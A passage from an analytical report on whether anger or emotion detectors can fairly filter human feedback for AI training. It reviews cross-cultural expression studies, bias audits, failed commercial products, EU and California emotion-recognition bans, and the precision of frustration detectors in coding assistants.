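*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* also found little evidence of universal emotion perception, in two studies in Tanzania. In an experiment with vocal sounds, Gendron (2014) found that Himba listeners beat chance only when the wrong answers differed from the right one in valence, as one would expect if they could hear whether a sound was pleasant but not which emotion it expressed.

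Most emotion detectors also rely on forced choice. The software has to choose from the same list of emotion words that the annotators used. If a rater is squinting at small print, it must still assign one of those labels, and the closest may be "angry".

### When a gasp means a threat

The Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea differ from Westerners in which face they match to anger, the emotion a feedback filter would look for. In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) showed 36 Trobriand adolescents six faces and asked which person felt a particular emotion. The adolescents could also answer that none did, or that they didn't know. All 36 chose the smiling face for happiness. For anger, only 6% chose the scowling face, while 56% chose the gasping face, which Westerners usually take for fear. Another 36 adolescents matched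 the faces to social motives instead of emotions, and 69% chose the gasping face as the threat.

Crivelli and colleagues then checked this result with a story, a different model and new participants. They asked 58 Trobrianders and 58 Spaniards of similar age in Madrid which of four people was about to attack. Most Trobrianders (78%) chose the gasping face. The Spaniards most often chose the scowl, which a standard anger detector treats as anger, but only 47% of them did so.

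The photographs showed Westerners, and choosing a face to match anger is different from making that face when angry. But observers have recorded wide-eyed threat displays during fights in several small-scale societies. If an angry Trobriander made this face, a detector trained on Western labels would probably score it as fear, and a filter that removed only anger scores would leave that fear score in place.

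East Asian observers also seem to differ from Western ones. HuffPost describes an experiment in which Jack and colleagues (2012) tested 15 recent immigrants from East Asia and 15 white Westerners. Each person judged 4,800 faces, half with East Asian features and half with Western ones, and chose one of six emotions or "don't know". The researchers used the answers to work out which facial movements each person associated with each emotion. The Westerners' patterns formed six clusters, one per emotion, while the East Asians' patterns for the same emotion varied more. Discover's *Do people from different cultures express emotions differently?* questions how large the difference is, and each group had only 15 people. The six categories came from Western psychology, so the East Asians' patterns may have varied because the categories suited them badly, rather than because they had no shared idea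 of what anger looks like.

### The case for shared expressions

Defenders of universal expressions have evidence from small-scale societies too. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, describes how Ekman asked people in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised these expressions with high accuracy. Ekman's study examined how people make expressions, which is more relevant to emotion detection than how they interpret them, but the participants were posing on request.

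The largest study in favour is Cowen and Keltner's *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020), which used six million public videos from 144 countries. One neural network scored the facial expressions, and another identified the setting, such as a wedding or a fireworks display. The researchers measured which expressions went with which settings in each of 12 world regions. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) reports that all 16 expressions had distinct associations worldwide, and that the regions shared 70% of the associations. For instance, expressions of amusement were more common in videos of practical jokes, and expressions of triumph in videos of sport.

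The network that identified settings could have used the faces as clues, which would have made the result circular. The researchers therefore identified the settings of half of the videos from titles and descriptions alone. The pattern was similar but slightly weaker.

Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* reports that English-speaking raters in India supplied all the labels used to train the expression network. They gave 273,599 ratings to 186,744 short clips. Barrett objected that these raters shared a culture and had to choose from emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl". The network therefore applied one group's idea of "awe" worldwide.

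This objection weakens some conclusions more than others. If the same facial movement appears at fireworks displays in Brazil and in Japan, that regularity is real whatever the raters in India called the movement. But the study can't show that Brazilians and Japanese would both call the movement awe, and it would miss any local expression that the raters didn't recognise as distinct. It also doesn't show what anyone felt. Cowen told Scientific American that the same expression at sporting events might go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another.

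Google also checked whether the network worked equally well across demographic groups, and Cowen and Prasad report consistent performance. The check covered the 16 of 28 expressions on which the network did best, and used a dataset with similar labels. If the labellers of the two datasets shared a bias, such as mistaking some groups' neutral faces for angry ones, the network could reproduce it and still pass.

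*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used labels from six countries rather than just one. In front of their webcams, 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela copied facial expressions from photographs. They also rated what each expression meant, choosing from 48 emotions and mental states in one of four languages. Because people of every background copied the same expressions, the neural network trained on their pictures could learn what the movements meant separately from whose face made them. It also learned each country's ratings separately, so the researchers didn't have to assume that "anger" and its Spanish translation mean the same thing.

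Of the 28 kinds of expression they found, 21, including anger, had much the same meaning in all six countries. Overall, 63% of the meaning was preserved, and the remaining 37% reflects cultural differences, imperfect translation and sampling error. Here too, several of the researchers worked for Hume AI, but the design answers Barrett's objection fairly well. People with webcams in Ethiopia and India are also more like the raters AI companies hire than the Himba are.

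Even so, one of the differences could lead a feedback filter to misread raters. People in three of the countries associated one expression with determination, while people elsewhere associated it with anger or joy. A rater concentrating on two long answers might well look determined, and a detector trained on labels from a country where that expression is read as anger could flag her as angry. Brooks and colleagues also measured only what expressions convey to other people and to the person copying them, not what someone making them spontaneously would feel.

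### Race and skin colour

Audits of software show larger problems within a single set of labels. In 2018 Lauren Rhue tested commercial programs on a small set of photographs with two racial categories and found that they assigned more negative emotions to Black faces. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) ran two high-scoring models on FairFace, a collection of photographs that annotators had sorted into seven categories by perceived race. They drew up to 50 photographs for each combination of race and predicted emotion, then checked by eye whether the people the models had labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were smiling or neutral.

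| Perceived race | Smiling | Neutral | Smiling or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 84.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 89.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 79.3% |

More than half of the White faces that the models labelled negative were neutral, so those labels were wrong unless the people were hiding real displeasure. About five in six of the Black faces labelled negative were smiling or neutral. For Latino and Middle Eastern faces, the difference from White faces in the share smiling was too small to rule out chance, but the share that were neutral differed clearly from White faces for every other group.

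These figures give the share of negative labels that went to smiling people, not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of smiling people who got negative labels. The figures can differ between groups even when the false-alarm rate is the same. Suppose a model labels 4% of smiling people as negative in each of two groups of 1,000 photographs, and gives 100 negative labels in each group. If 600 people are smiling in the first group and 850 in the second, then smiling people receive 24% of the negative labels in the first group and 34% in the second. An auditor has to count the smiles in each group's photographs to rule this out. The figures are still a serious warning, especially for an employer whose raters spend most of the day with neutral faces.

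Khan and Stinson also examined samples of the two datasets used to train the models. Only 4% of the images showed people with the darkest skin tones, too few to tell whether the annotators had been biased as well. Adding more dark-skinned faces would help if the models lacked examples, but not if annotators labelled those faces as angrier. The datasets are supposed to show natural expressions, but about 41% of the images were posed by Khan and Stinson's criteria. Since cultures differ in how people perform emotions, the posing may add to the bias.

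### Dialect, age and disability

Using text instead of faces removes skin colour as a source of error, but not dialect. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research on Perspective, a widely used program that scores how toxic a comment is. That research found that Perspective was more likely to give high scores to comments in African American English than to other comments, and that it tended to score harmless tweets by drag queens as more toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. Toxicity is different from anger, but a text-based anger detector relies on many of the same cues, such as swear words and blunt phrasing.

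Goyal and colleagues asked three groups of American raters, who identified as African American, LGBTQ or neither, to label the same comments. The raters' identity significantly affected how they labelled attacks on identity groups. A filter that removed more of one group's labels would therefore leave a chatbot trained on the rest worse at recognising such attacks, especially in comments where that group's members notice what others miss.

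Information about who wrote a post seems to help multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, very little. When Li and colleagues added each author's age group, gender and race to the prompt, the models' labels for social media posts improved only marginally. The models are now old and all the authors lived in the United States, so the test doesn't show how a current model would do with raters abroad. The gap between English and Swahili in the SemEval results suggests that differences between languages are much larger than differences within one.

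Sex and age can also affect how well a face matches a feeling, as the weaker results for women's anxiety and for older adults suggested. Disability could affect an individual's results far more. If a rater's facial muscles are paralysed, the corners of her lips may not move even when she is delighted, and software that relies on that movement will score her as neutral or worse. Some autistic people show emotion in ways that other people misjudge, and annotators' misjudgements become training labels. A good average across thousands of faces wouldn't reveal either error, and FairFace's labels for race, gender and age wouldn't help an auditor find them.

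### When separate thresholds help

The obvious repair is to recalibrate, by setting a higher threshold for the group with more false alarms. Whether this works depends on why the detector misreads them. Suppose calm raters in the first group have anger scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while angry raters' scores have a mean of 2 and the same spread. A threshold of 1.28 flags 10% of the calm raters and 76% of the angry ones. The second group's false-alarm rate of 25% could arise because the detector scores everyone in it too high, or because its scores for them are noisier:

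| Second group's scores | Threshold | Calm raters flagged | Angry raters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 too high | 1.28 | 25% | 91% |
| 0.61 too high | 1.89 | 10% | 76% |
| 1.9 times as spread out | 1.28 | 25% | 65% |
| 1.9 times as spread out | 2.43 | 10% | 41% |

If the second group's scores are simply too high, as they might be for people with naturally lowered brows, the new threshold makes the detector equally accurate for both groups. If the scores are noisier, the new threshold equalises the false alarm rates, but the detector now finds only 41% of the angry raters in the second group. Changing the threshold can't add information that the scores don't contain, so the detector needs better training data for this group or shouldn't be used on it.

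Recalibration also requires collecting sensitive information about workers to know who belongs to which group. Goyal and colleagues left this to the vendor, which recruited raters by self-described identity and passed on their labels under pseudonyms. Combining demographic traits also creates many groups. Li and colleagues had 18, from three age groups, two genders and three races, and struggled to find even ten people for some of them. Comparing each rater's scores with her own usual level would avoid demographic records and could correct for a resting face that looks sad, but it wouldn't help with a rater who smiles when she is angry.

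The developer also has to know who was calm, because a group that is flagged more often may really be angrier. If the detector flags 25% of one group and 10% of another, perhaps the chatbot works badly in the first group's language. Adjusting the thresholds to equalize the flag rates would conceal this. Deleting every angry mark would conceal it too, even if the detector were perfect. If 5% of one group and 20% of an equally large one are angry, the deletion cuts the second group's share of the remaining marks to 45.7%. That is almost the same loss as in the example with false alarms, and the missing marks come from the people with most to complain about.

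## Learning from commercial failures and the laws that followed

Companies have sold emotion inference to recruiters, advertisers and banks for years, so a developer considering an anger detector can look at how earlier products fared. Several of the best-known products have disappeared. A company may drop a product because it gives wrong answers or because it adds too little to be worth the complaints, and outsiders often can't tell which because few companies publish tests of what they sell.

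### Eight products and fourteen people

Buyers have had little help in choosing between products. *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* (Küster, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) describes a market with plenty of face-reading software but a lack of tests comparing the systems. Two of the same researchers worked on *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020), which tested eight products on the same 937 short videos.

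About half the videos showed people posing one of six emotions on instruction. The rest showed students reacting to scenes from films and television. Fourteen people also watched all the videos and chose one of the six emotions or "no/other emotion" for each.

| | Answers that matched the label |
|---|---|
| Human observers | 72.5% |
| Facet (Emotient) | 61.9% |
| FaceReader (VicarVision) | 57.3% |
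| EmotionRecognition (Neurodata Lab) | 56.8% |
| FaceAnalysis (Visage Technologies) | 55.1% |
| Cognitive Services (Microsoft) | 52.6% |
| Affdex (Affectiva) | 50.5% |
| EmotionalTracking (MorphCast) | 48.6% |
| FaceVideo (CrowdEmotion) | 48.4% |

Each product's score has a margin of error of about three points, so the order in the middle of the table is unreliable. All eight products scored above the 29% that a program would have scored by always answering "happy", so they all detected something. The two best came close to the human observers on posed expressions, but most products did worse on spontaneous ones.

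Dupré and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which scores depended heavily on how exaggerated the expressions were. Facet scored 97% on photographs of posed expressions but 63% on videos of people imitating real-life ones. An earlier version of Facet recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions, about the same as people (88%), but only 21% of subtle ones, compared with 79% for people. The figures for subtle expressions are the relevant ones for raters working alone at a desk.

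The products' confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones only fairly well on posed expressions. Agreement among the 14 people did so almost perfectly, and their answer was more likely to match the label when more of them agreed on an emotion. The weakness of the products' confidence scores matters to a developer who wants to weight marks by an anger score.

Only three of the 470 spontaneous videos were labelled "anger", so the test provides almost no evidence of how well the software recognises anger that nobody is acting. It also can't show how often the software finds anger in a calm face, because every video supposedly contained an emotion. These are the two things a buyer of a feedback filter would most want to know. The labels on the spontaneous videos came from the people who built the collection, not from the students in the videos, so this is another test of agreement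 with observers.

These versions are now more than six years old, as vendors can fairly point out, and Dupré and colleagues warned that newer releases might give different results. The commercial software in Choi and colleagues' 2026 study recognised smiles well, but recognising expressions more accurately doesn't by itself show what a person feels.

### HireVue and the value of a smile

HireVue, an American company, sells software for video job interviews. Applicants answer set questions in front of a webcam, and algorithms assess their answers. According to Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021), employers received an assessment of each applicant's suitability along with measures of traits such as "dependability" and "emotional intelligence". About 700 companies used HireVue's technology, including Unilever and Hilton, though some used it only to transcribe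 answers.

In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about HireVue. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company claimed to collect "tens of thousands" of biometric data points from interviews, including "emotions", and fed them into secret algorithms. EPIC (2021) called the tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias, and accused HireVue of deceiving people by denying that it used facial recognition.

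HireVue (2021) announced in a January 2021 press release that it had removed facial analysis from all new assessments early in 2020. It said software had become so much better at analysing language that faces no longer added significant value. Its chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), gave the same reason in *Industry leadership* and said she hoped other companies would follow.

Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, reports that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of the predictive power for most jobs, and about 4% for jobs dealing with customers. If these figures refer to the variation in job performance that the model explains, the nonverbal data barely improved its predictions. For example, a model whose predictions correlate at 0.300 with performance explains 9% of the variation. Increasing that by 4%, to 9.36%, raises the correlation to 0.306,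 and increasing it by 0.25% leaves the correlation at 0.300, to three decimal places.

This is a measurement of incremental validity, and it's the most useful part of the HireVue case for a developer. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* quotes Zuloaga as saying that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely". If so, the software could have measured smiles perfectly and still added almost nothing, because the words already contained the same information. A rater's facial expressions could likewise add little to the rater's typed comment, though only a test on raters would settle that.

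HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told Wired that facial analysis "was adding some value for customers, but it wasn't worth the concern". This is broadly consistent with the company's research, since a feature that adds little value is hard to defend once it draws complaints. HireVue removed the feature a few months after EPIC filed its complaint.

The company also published an outside audit, which concluded that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors examined one representative use, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers, and told SHRM that this was not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's algorithms. The audit assessed fairness, and a system can treat groups equally while predicting poorly for all of them. Merve Hickok, a lecturer on AI ethics, told SHRM that nobody had independently validated facial analysis as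 a predictor of job success.

So HireVue's withdrawal is good evidence that analysing faces added little to analysing words in its own models. It doesn't prove that the software misread faces, because HireVue was predicting job performance, and a model can do that without identifying emotions correctly. The company continued to analyse voices, although Zuloaga described pauses and tone as small factors that the company was checking for bias.

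### Microsoft's doubts about the idea

Microsoft's Face service let other companies send a photograph and get scores for eight emotional states, including anger, contempt and neutral. In June 2022 Microsoft closed this feature to new customers and gave existing ones a year to stop using it. Microsoft retired the service's estimates of gender and age at the same time.

Microsoft's decision is better described as a withdrawal over validity and possible misuse than as an admission of a measured error rate. Its reasons were that scientists disagree about what emotions are, that inferences from faces might not carry over between uses, regions and groups of people, and that the feature raised privacy concerns. Microsoft didn't announce that the feature had failed a test, but there was independent evidence against it. The feature matched 52.6% of the labels in Dupré and colleagues' comparison, and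 it was one of the programs in which Rhue had found more negative scores for Black faces.

The worry about different uses applies especially to a supplier like Microsoft, which couldn't check what thousands of customers would do with an anger score. A developer with one group of raters and one task could, at least in principle, check how the score is used. Microsoft kept the technology for some controlled purposes, such as an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. If the app misjudges a friend's expression, the mistake is a nuisance that the user can often correct by asking the friend.

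### A lie detector for travellers

iBorderCtrl was a research project that received about €4.5 million from the EU and ran from 2016 to 2019, with pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers answered questions from an animated border guard on a screen, and software scored their small facial movements for signs of lying. Deception isn't an emotion, but the inference is of the same kind, from a face to a state of mind.

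In an early laboratory test, the developers told about 30 volunteers either to lie or to tell the truth, and the software classified roughly three-quarters of them correctly. The sample was small, and people who lie on instruction have nothing at stake. Even if the software had been as accurate at a real border, most of the people it flagged would have been honest. If one traveller in a hundred lied, then out of 10,000 travellers it would flag 75 of the 100 liars and 2,475 of the 9,900 honest people, so 97% of those flagged would be honest.

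A journalist who tried the system at the Serbian–Hungarian border in 2019 said she had answered every question truthfully, but the software classed four of her 16 answers as lies. One person's experience can't establish an error rate, though a result like this is what one would expect from 75% accuracy. The project's defenders replied that it was research, not a finished product, and that a human guard would have made the final decision. At the rates above, though, only one in 34 of the travellers flagged for the guard would have been lying.

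The project ended without becoming a regular part of border control. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, sued for its documents. EU judges ordered the release of some but let the rest stay secret, partly to protect the commercial interests of the companies involved. The public paid for a lie detector whose accuracy it still can't assess. This is a failure of validation, and we don't know whether a larger test would have shown that the software worked poorly or not at all.

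### A bank that analysed its callers

Of these cases, Budapest Bank's is the closest to AI feedback. The bank used software to analyse recorded customer service calls, including the emotions in the speakers' voices, so that staff could find dissatisfied customers and call them back. A developer who routes angry conversations to a reviewer would be doing much the same.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that Hungary's data protection authority ruled in 2022 that the bank had broken several principles of EU data protection law, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in calls. The recordings also captured the bank's own employees, and the authority wanted their interests weighed separately because people in a subordinate position are vulnerable. It ruled against the bank while treating the voice data as ordinary personal data, not as biometric data in the special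 category that gets extra protection.

The ruling was based on how the bank handled people's data, so showing that the software rarely misread callers wouldn't have been much of a defence. A developer can lose the use of a detector without anyone proving that it was inaccurate.

### What the EU bans

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies from selling, installing or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

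The lawmakers doubted the science, listing "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as shortcomings. Barrett and colleagues had used nearly the same criteria two years before the Commission proposed the Act. The lawmakers also cited the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and between schools and students. A much better detector would weaken the scientific objection, but it would not reduce the power imbalance and might make it worse.

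The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, don't bind the courts, but companies and regulators will start from them. The guidelines interpret the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, meaning data that come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. These characteristics include faces, voices, posture, heartbeat and the way someone presses the keys on a keyboard.

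The ban does not cover emotion inference from text alone. The Commission's example is a system that infers emotion from text to define the style or tone of an article, which differs from scoring a worker's comments. But its list of exclusions covers any system that infers emotions or sentiments without biometric data. The ban would therefore not apply to a detector that used only the words of a rater's comment, but would apply if the detector also used the rater's typing rhythm.

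The ban draws some fine distinctions. Software may count how often a newsreader smiles, because a smile is an observable movement, but it may not infer that she is happy. Calling the output an "angry attitude" instead of anger makes no difference. Tiredness and pain are physical states, so the ban does not cover a camera that detects a rater falling asleep, but it does cover one that infers boredom. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that tired and pained faces can easily be mistaken for emotional ones, and that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify whether a mood is an emotion.

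It also raises a larger doubt about the definition of biometric data. EU data protection law uses the term only for data that can identify a particular person, and the AI Act's preamble says the term should be interpreted in the light of that law. The Commission chose the broader meaning. If a court preferred the narrower one, a detector that measured frowns but could not identify the person frowning might fall outside the ban. A developer who relied on the narrower meaning would risk a court agreeing with the Commission's published view.

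### The medical and safety exceptions

The exceptions give employers little room to install a detector for the raters' own good, even though some raters read disturbing material all day. The European Commission limits therapeutic uses to approved medical devices, and says this excludes general monitoring of stress at work and systems meant to detect burnout or depression in employees. A camera that detected the prolonged strain Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry about would almost certainly be illegal, even if the employer used it only to offer people a rest.

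Safety means protecting life and health, not property. An employer may measure stress or lapses of concentration when these would create a specific danger, such as around dangerous machines or chemicals. The employer must show an objective need, consider less intrusive methods and use the data only for that purpose. A badly judged chatbot answer could conceivably harm somebody later, but that risk is much more remote than the danger of an operator losing concentration beside a machine. Even a company that had lawfully collected stress data for safety couldn't use them to decide whose marks to delete.

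The Commission allows emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, such as practice in handling difficult calls, as long as managers responsible for staffing don't see the results and the results don't affect the employee's job. A feedback filter is hard to fit into this exception because its purpose is to change the company's data, not to train the rater.

### What changed in 2026

The EU's amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The amendments didn't lift the emotion ban. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, describes two new prohibitions, on AI that generates child abuse material and on AI that generates sexual images of people who haven't consented.

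The amendments delayed the rules for emotion recognition outside work and education. The Act classes these systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, companies now have until 2 December 2027 to comply.

The EU's rules on platform work may matter more to many raters than the AI Act's ban. The Commission notes that these rules apply from December 2026. They forbid digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. Unlike the AI Act's ban, this prohibition isn't limited to biometric data, so it can cover typed comments. The rules come in a directive, which each member state had to write into its own law by 2 December. How well they protect a rater will depend on her country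 and on whether the company that gives her work counts as a platform.

### California's shorter and broader ban

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using a "workplace surveillance tool that uses artificial intelligence" on employees to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state. It also bans the collection of neural data, meaning measurements of activity in an employee's nervous system. The law sets no start date. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains that California laws without one generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, which here is 2027.

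The law differs from the EU's mainly in how it treats text. According to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 1883* (2026), the draft of March 2026 defined emotion recognition in terms of biometric data. The final version isn't limited to biometric data, and its definition of a surveillance tool includes any application that collects employees' "communications" by means other than direct observation by a person. An AI system that scored raters' typed comments for anger would fit this description. Nobody has yet tested this in court, and an employer could argue that a form for submitting work isn't surveillance, but the law's wording counts against that argument.

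In other ways, lawmakers narrowed the bill substantially. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that the bill began with broad restrictions on facial recognition, gait analysis, and inferring traits such as religion or disability, which later versions dropped. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, the bill's author also gave up employees' right to sue while the bill was in the Senate. Only the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring a case.

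The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, but the law doesn't define how to count violations. Suppose a company scores 2,000 comments from 40 raters. It could owe up to $20,000 in penalties if each rater counts as one violation, or up to $1 million if each comment does. The enforcing official can also seek punitive damages, legal costs, and a court order for the company to stop.

The law doesn't prevent employers from using surveillance tools "to ensure safety", but it doesn't define that phrase. Employers may also use such tools in some aviation, space, military and national security work if they reasonably need them to comply with a federal rule or contract. An ordinary chatbot developer couldn't rely on this second exemption, though a developer training a system for the armed forces might try to.

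### Paid raters and consumers

The two bans give different answers for the people whose feedback a developer might want to score.

| Whose emotion, and from what | EU AI Act's ban | California's AB 1883, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rater's face or voice | Applies | Applies if she is an employee |
| Paid rater's typed words | Doesn't apply | Probably applies if she is an employee |
| Consumer's face or voice | Doesn't apply, but the system is high-risk | Doesn't apply |
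| Consumer's typed words | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The ban applies most clearly to a company that tracks paid raters' emotions by webcam. The Commission says that a call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, and tracking raters' anger would be the same practice. The ban still covers a rater who freelances from home, because the Commission counts virtual spaces as workplaces and includes contractors, trainees and volunteers. The rater's consent doesn't exempt the company, because the Act has no exception for consent.

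The legal position is less certain if the rater works in Manila for a company in California. The AI Act can apply to companies outside the EU when they use an AI system's output inside it. The company uses the detector's output, an anger score, in California, but the chatbot trained on the filtered marks may have millions of European users. A lawyer would have to judge whether that is enough for the Act to apply. Under California's law, it is similarly unclear who counts as an employee. The law defines employing someone very broadly, as engaging or permitting a person to work, and it includes companies that get their workers through a labour contractor. A developer therefore can't assume that raters hired through a vendor fall outside the law.

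The EU's ban leaves developers some room to score a paid rater's typed comments for anger, but other rules limit it. If the company uses the scores to judge her performance or assign her tasks, the system may be high-risk under the Act's separate provisions on employment. Data protection law also applies to the comments, and the platform-work rules may forbid the scoring outright. A developer could avoid most of these problems by using time spent and past agreement to predict whether a second rater would overturn a mark, without inferring anyone's emotions, though the data would still be personal.

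These bans protect consumers less. The European Commission says that a call centre may track anger in its customers' voices, for instance to help employees cope with angry callers. A company that infers emotion from consumers' faces or voices has to tell them so, and will have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027. Neither duty applies if the company scores only the words they type, though it must still comply with data protection law and the Act's prohibitions on harmful manipulation. European law is therefore most permissive about the detectors that are cheapest to build, because of the type of data they use. Li and colleagues' results give no reason to think that text is a safer basis for judging what a person feels.

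Some users are both consumers and workers. A software engineer who dictates "no, revert it" to a coding assistant is a customer of the company that makes it, but she is also at work, and her voice is biometric data. The Commission's examples treat customers and employees as different people, but the ban covers emotion inference "in the areas of workplace and education institutions" and doesn't require the employer to be the one doing it. If the company wanted to use the anger in her voice, it would have to argue that she wasn't at work while speaking to the assistant.

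## Calculating what a filter or weight does to the feedback

Engineers who get annoyed with a coding assistant often show it in their messages. At least two companies have built software that searches for this annoyance. Anthropic's software matches swear words, while the Qwen Team had a language model read whole conversations.

### Swear words in Claude Code

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding assistant. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the code uses a fixed list of text patterns, not AI, to scan users' messages for profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating", and appears to log that the user was negative. The list in Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026) is in English and includes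 "wtf", "horrible" and "awful". It would therefore match "please tidy up this horrible function of mine" but not "no, revert it".

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed that the log is "one of the signals we use" to judge whether people are having a good experience, and said that the team plots it on a dashboard (Tangermann, *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language*). Kim examined the code on the day it appeared (*The Claude Code Source Leak*, 2026) and told Scientific American that the signal doesn't change the model's responses and is "just a product health metric" for comparing releases. Another developer found a fuller mood classification that runs only for Anthropic's employees, and a prompt that invites a frustrated employee to share the conversation.

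Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company uses the log for anything else. The leaked program runs on the user's own computer, so it can't show what happens to the data afterwards, and Anthropic didn't respond to Scientific American's request for comment. There is no public evidence that the matches affect training. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, warned in the magazine's article that a signal collected for one purpose can end up being used for others.

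A list that makes too many errors to work as a filter can still be useful for a dashboard. Let b be the share of messages that come from frustrated users, s the share of those messages that the list matches, and a the share of all other messages that it matches by mistake. The dashboard then shows bs + (1 − b)a. If the list matches 5% of frustrated messages and 1% of the rest, a rise in frustration from 10% to 15% of messages raises the dashboard's figure from 1.4% to 1.6%, which is easy to see across millions of messages. As a filter, the same list would miss 95% of the frustrated messages, and when 10% of messages are frustrated, about two-thirds of its matches would be mistakes.

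The dashboard also depends on people's habits staying the same. One Slashdot commenter had deliberately used words of frustration, hoping Anthropic would treat them as feedback. If the publicity led more people to do this, the line would rise without the product getting worse.

Real lists can be even less sensitive than the invented one. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) tested a list of insults, profanity and negative words that their company already used in an automated system for booking appointments and transferring people to staff. Three of their colleagues labeled 555 real conversations, roughly a third of them as frustrated. The list flagged only about 1% of the roughly 180 frustrated conversations. It flagged no others, so its precision was perfect, but that figure is based on one or two cases. Most frustrated users repeated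 themselves or asked for a human rather than swearing at the system.

### Whether the complaint was fair

The Qwen Team's model judged each user's attitude and whether the criticism was fair. *The Verification Horizon* reports both labels for 125,528 of the engineers' conversations with the coding assistant, divided into 535,737 rounds.

Tone does not affect fairness under the instructions, so a harsh message that is right about the answer counts as reasonable. One of the published examples, "I'm going crazy, you stop after every sentence now", could be a reasonable complaint about a broken assistant. In the instructions' example of an unfair complaint, a user calls the assistant ridiculous for failing to read a file that another program on the user's machine had locked. Both messages sound annoyed, so an anger detector would have no basis for distinguishing them.

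The labelling model classified 98.9% of evaluations as reasonable. It classified about 0.8% of the negative ones, fewer than a thousand rounds, as unfair to the assistant. If these labels are accurate, this dataset contains very few unfair complaints for a filter to remove.

It might not be accurate, because the Qwen Team doesn't report checking these labels against human ones. The team did make that check for a different automated judge, which assesses coding tasks. The labelling model also received only a summary of the assistant's tool use. When an engineer wrote "still doesn't work", the model usually couldn't test the code and may have accepted the complaint as true. That would push the share of reasonable complaints towards 100%.

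The Qwen Team's main evidence of consistency is that a model labelled users as negative in 60.8% of rounds in failed conversations and 7.6% in successful ones. The same model judged which conversations had failed, in the same reply, and presumably used the complaints as clues. We would expect this gap if complaints follow failures, but it would look much the same if the model treated every complaint as evidence of failure, fair or not.

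The engineers were also experts evaluating work they had asked for and could test. Tired raters judging essays for strangers might be unfair far more often than 0.8% of the time, so a developer can't assume the figure applies to them. It's still a reason not to assume that unfair feedback is common.

### How many alarms are correct

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on three rates. The base rate, b, is the share of cases in which the state sought is present. Sensitivity, s, is another name for recall, the share of those cases that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate, a, is the share of all other cases that it flags. Together they give the positive predictive value, another name for precision:

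Positive predictive value = bs / [bs + (1 − b)a].

Because this value depends on the base rate, a vendor can't promise it without knowing the customer's data. In Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' study, GPT-4o read whole conversations without any examples and had a sensitivity of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 17%. A third of the conversations showed frustration, and 74% of its alarms were correct. If only one conversation in ten had shown frustration, 39% of its alarms would have been correct at the same two rates. A current model would probably raise fewer false alarms than GPT-4o, which is old by now, but the people labelling the conversations agreed only moderately (0.48, corrected for chance), which limits how well any model could score.

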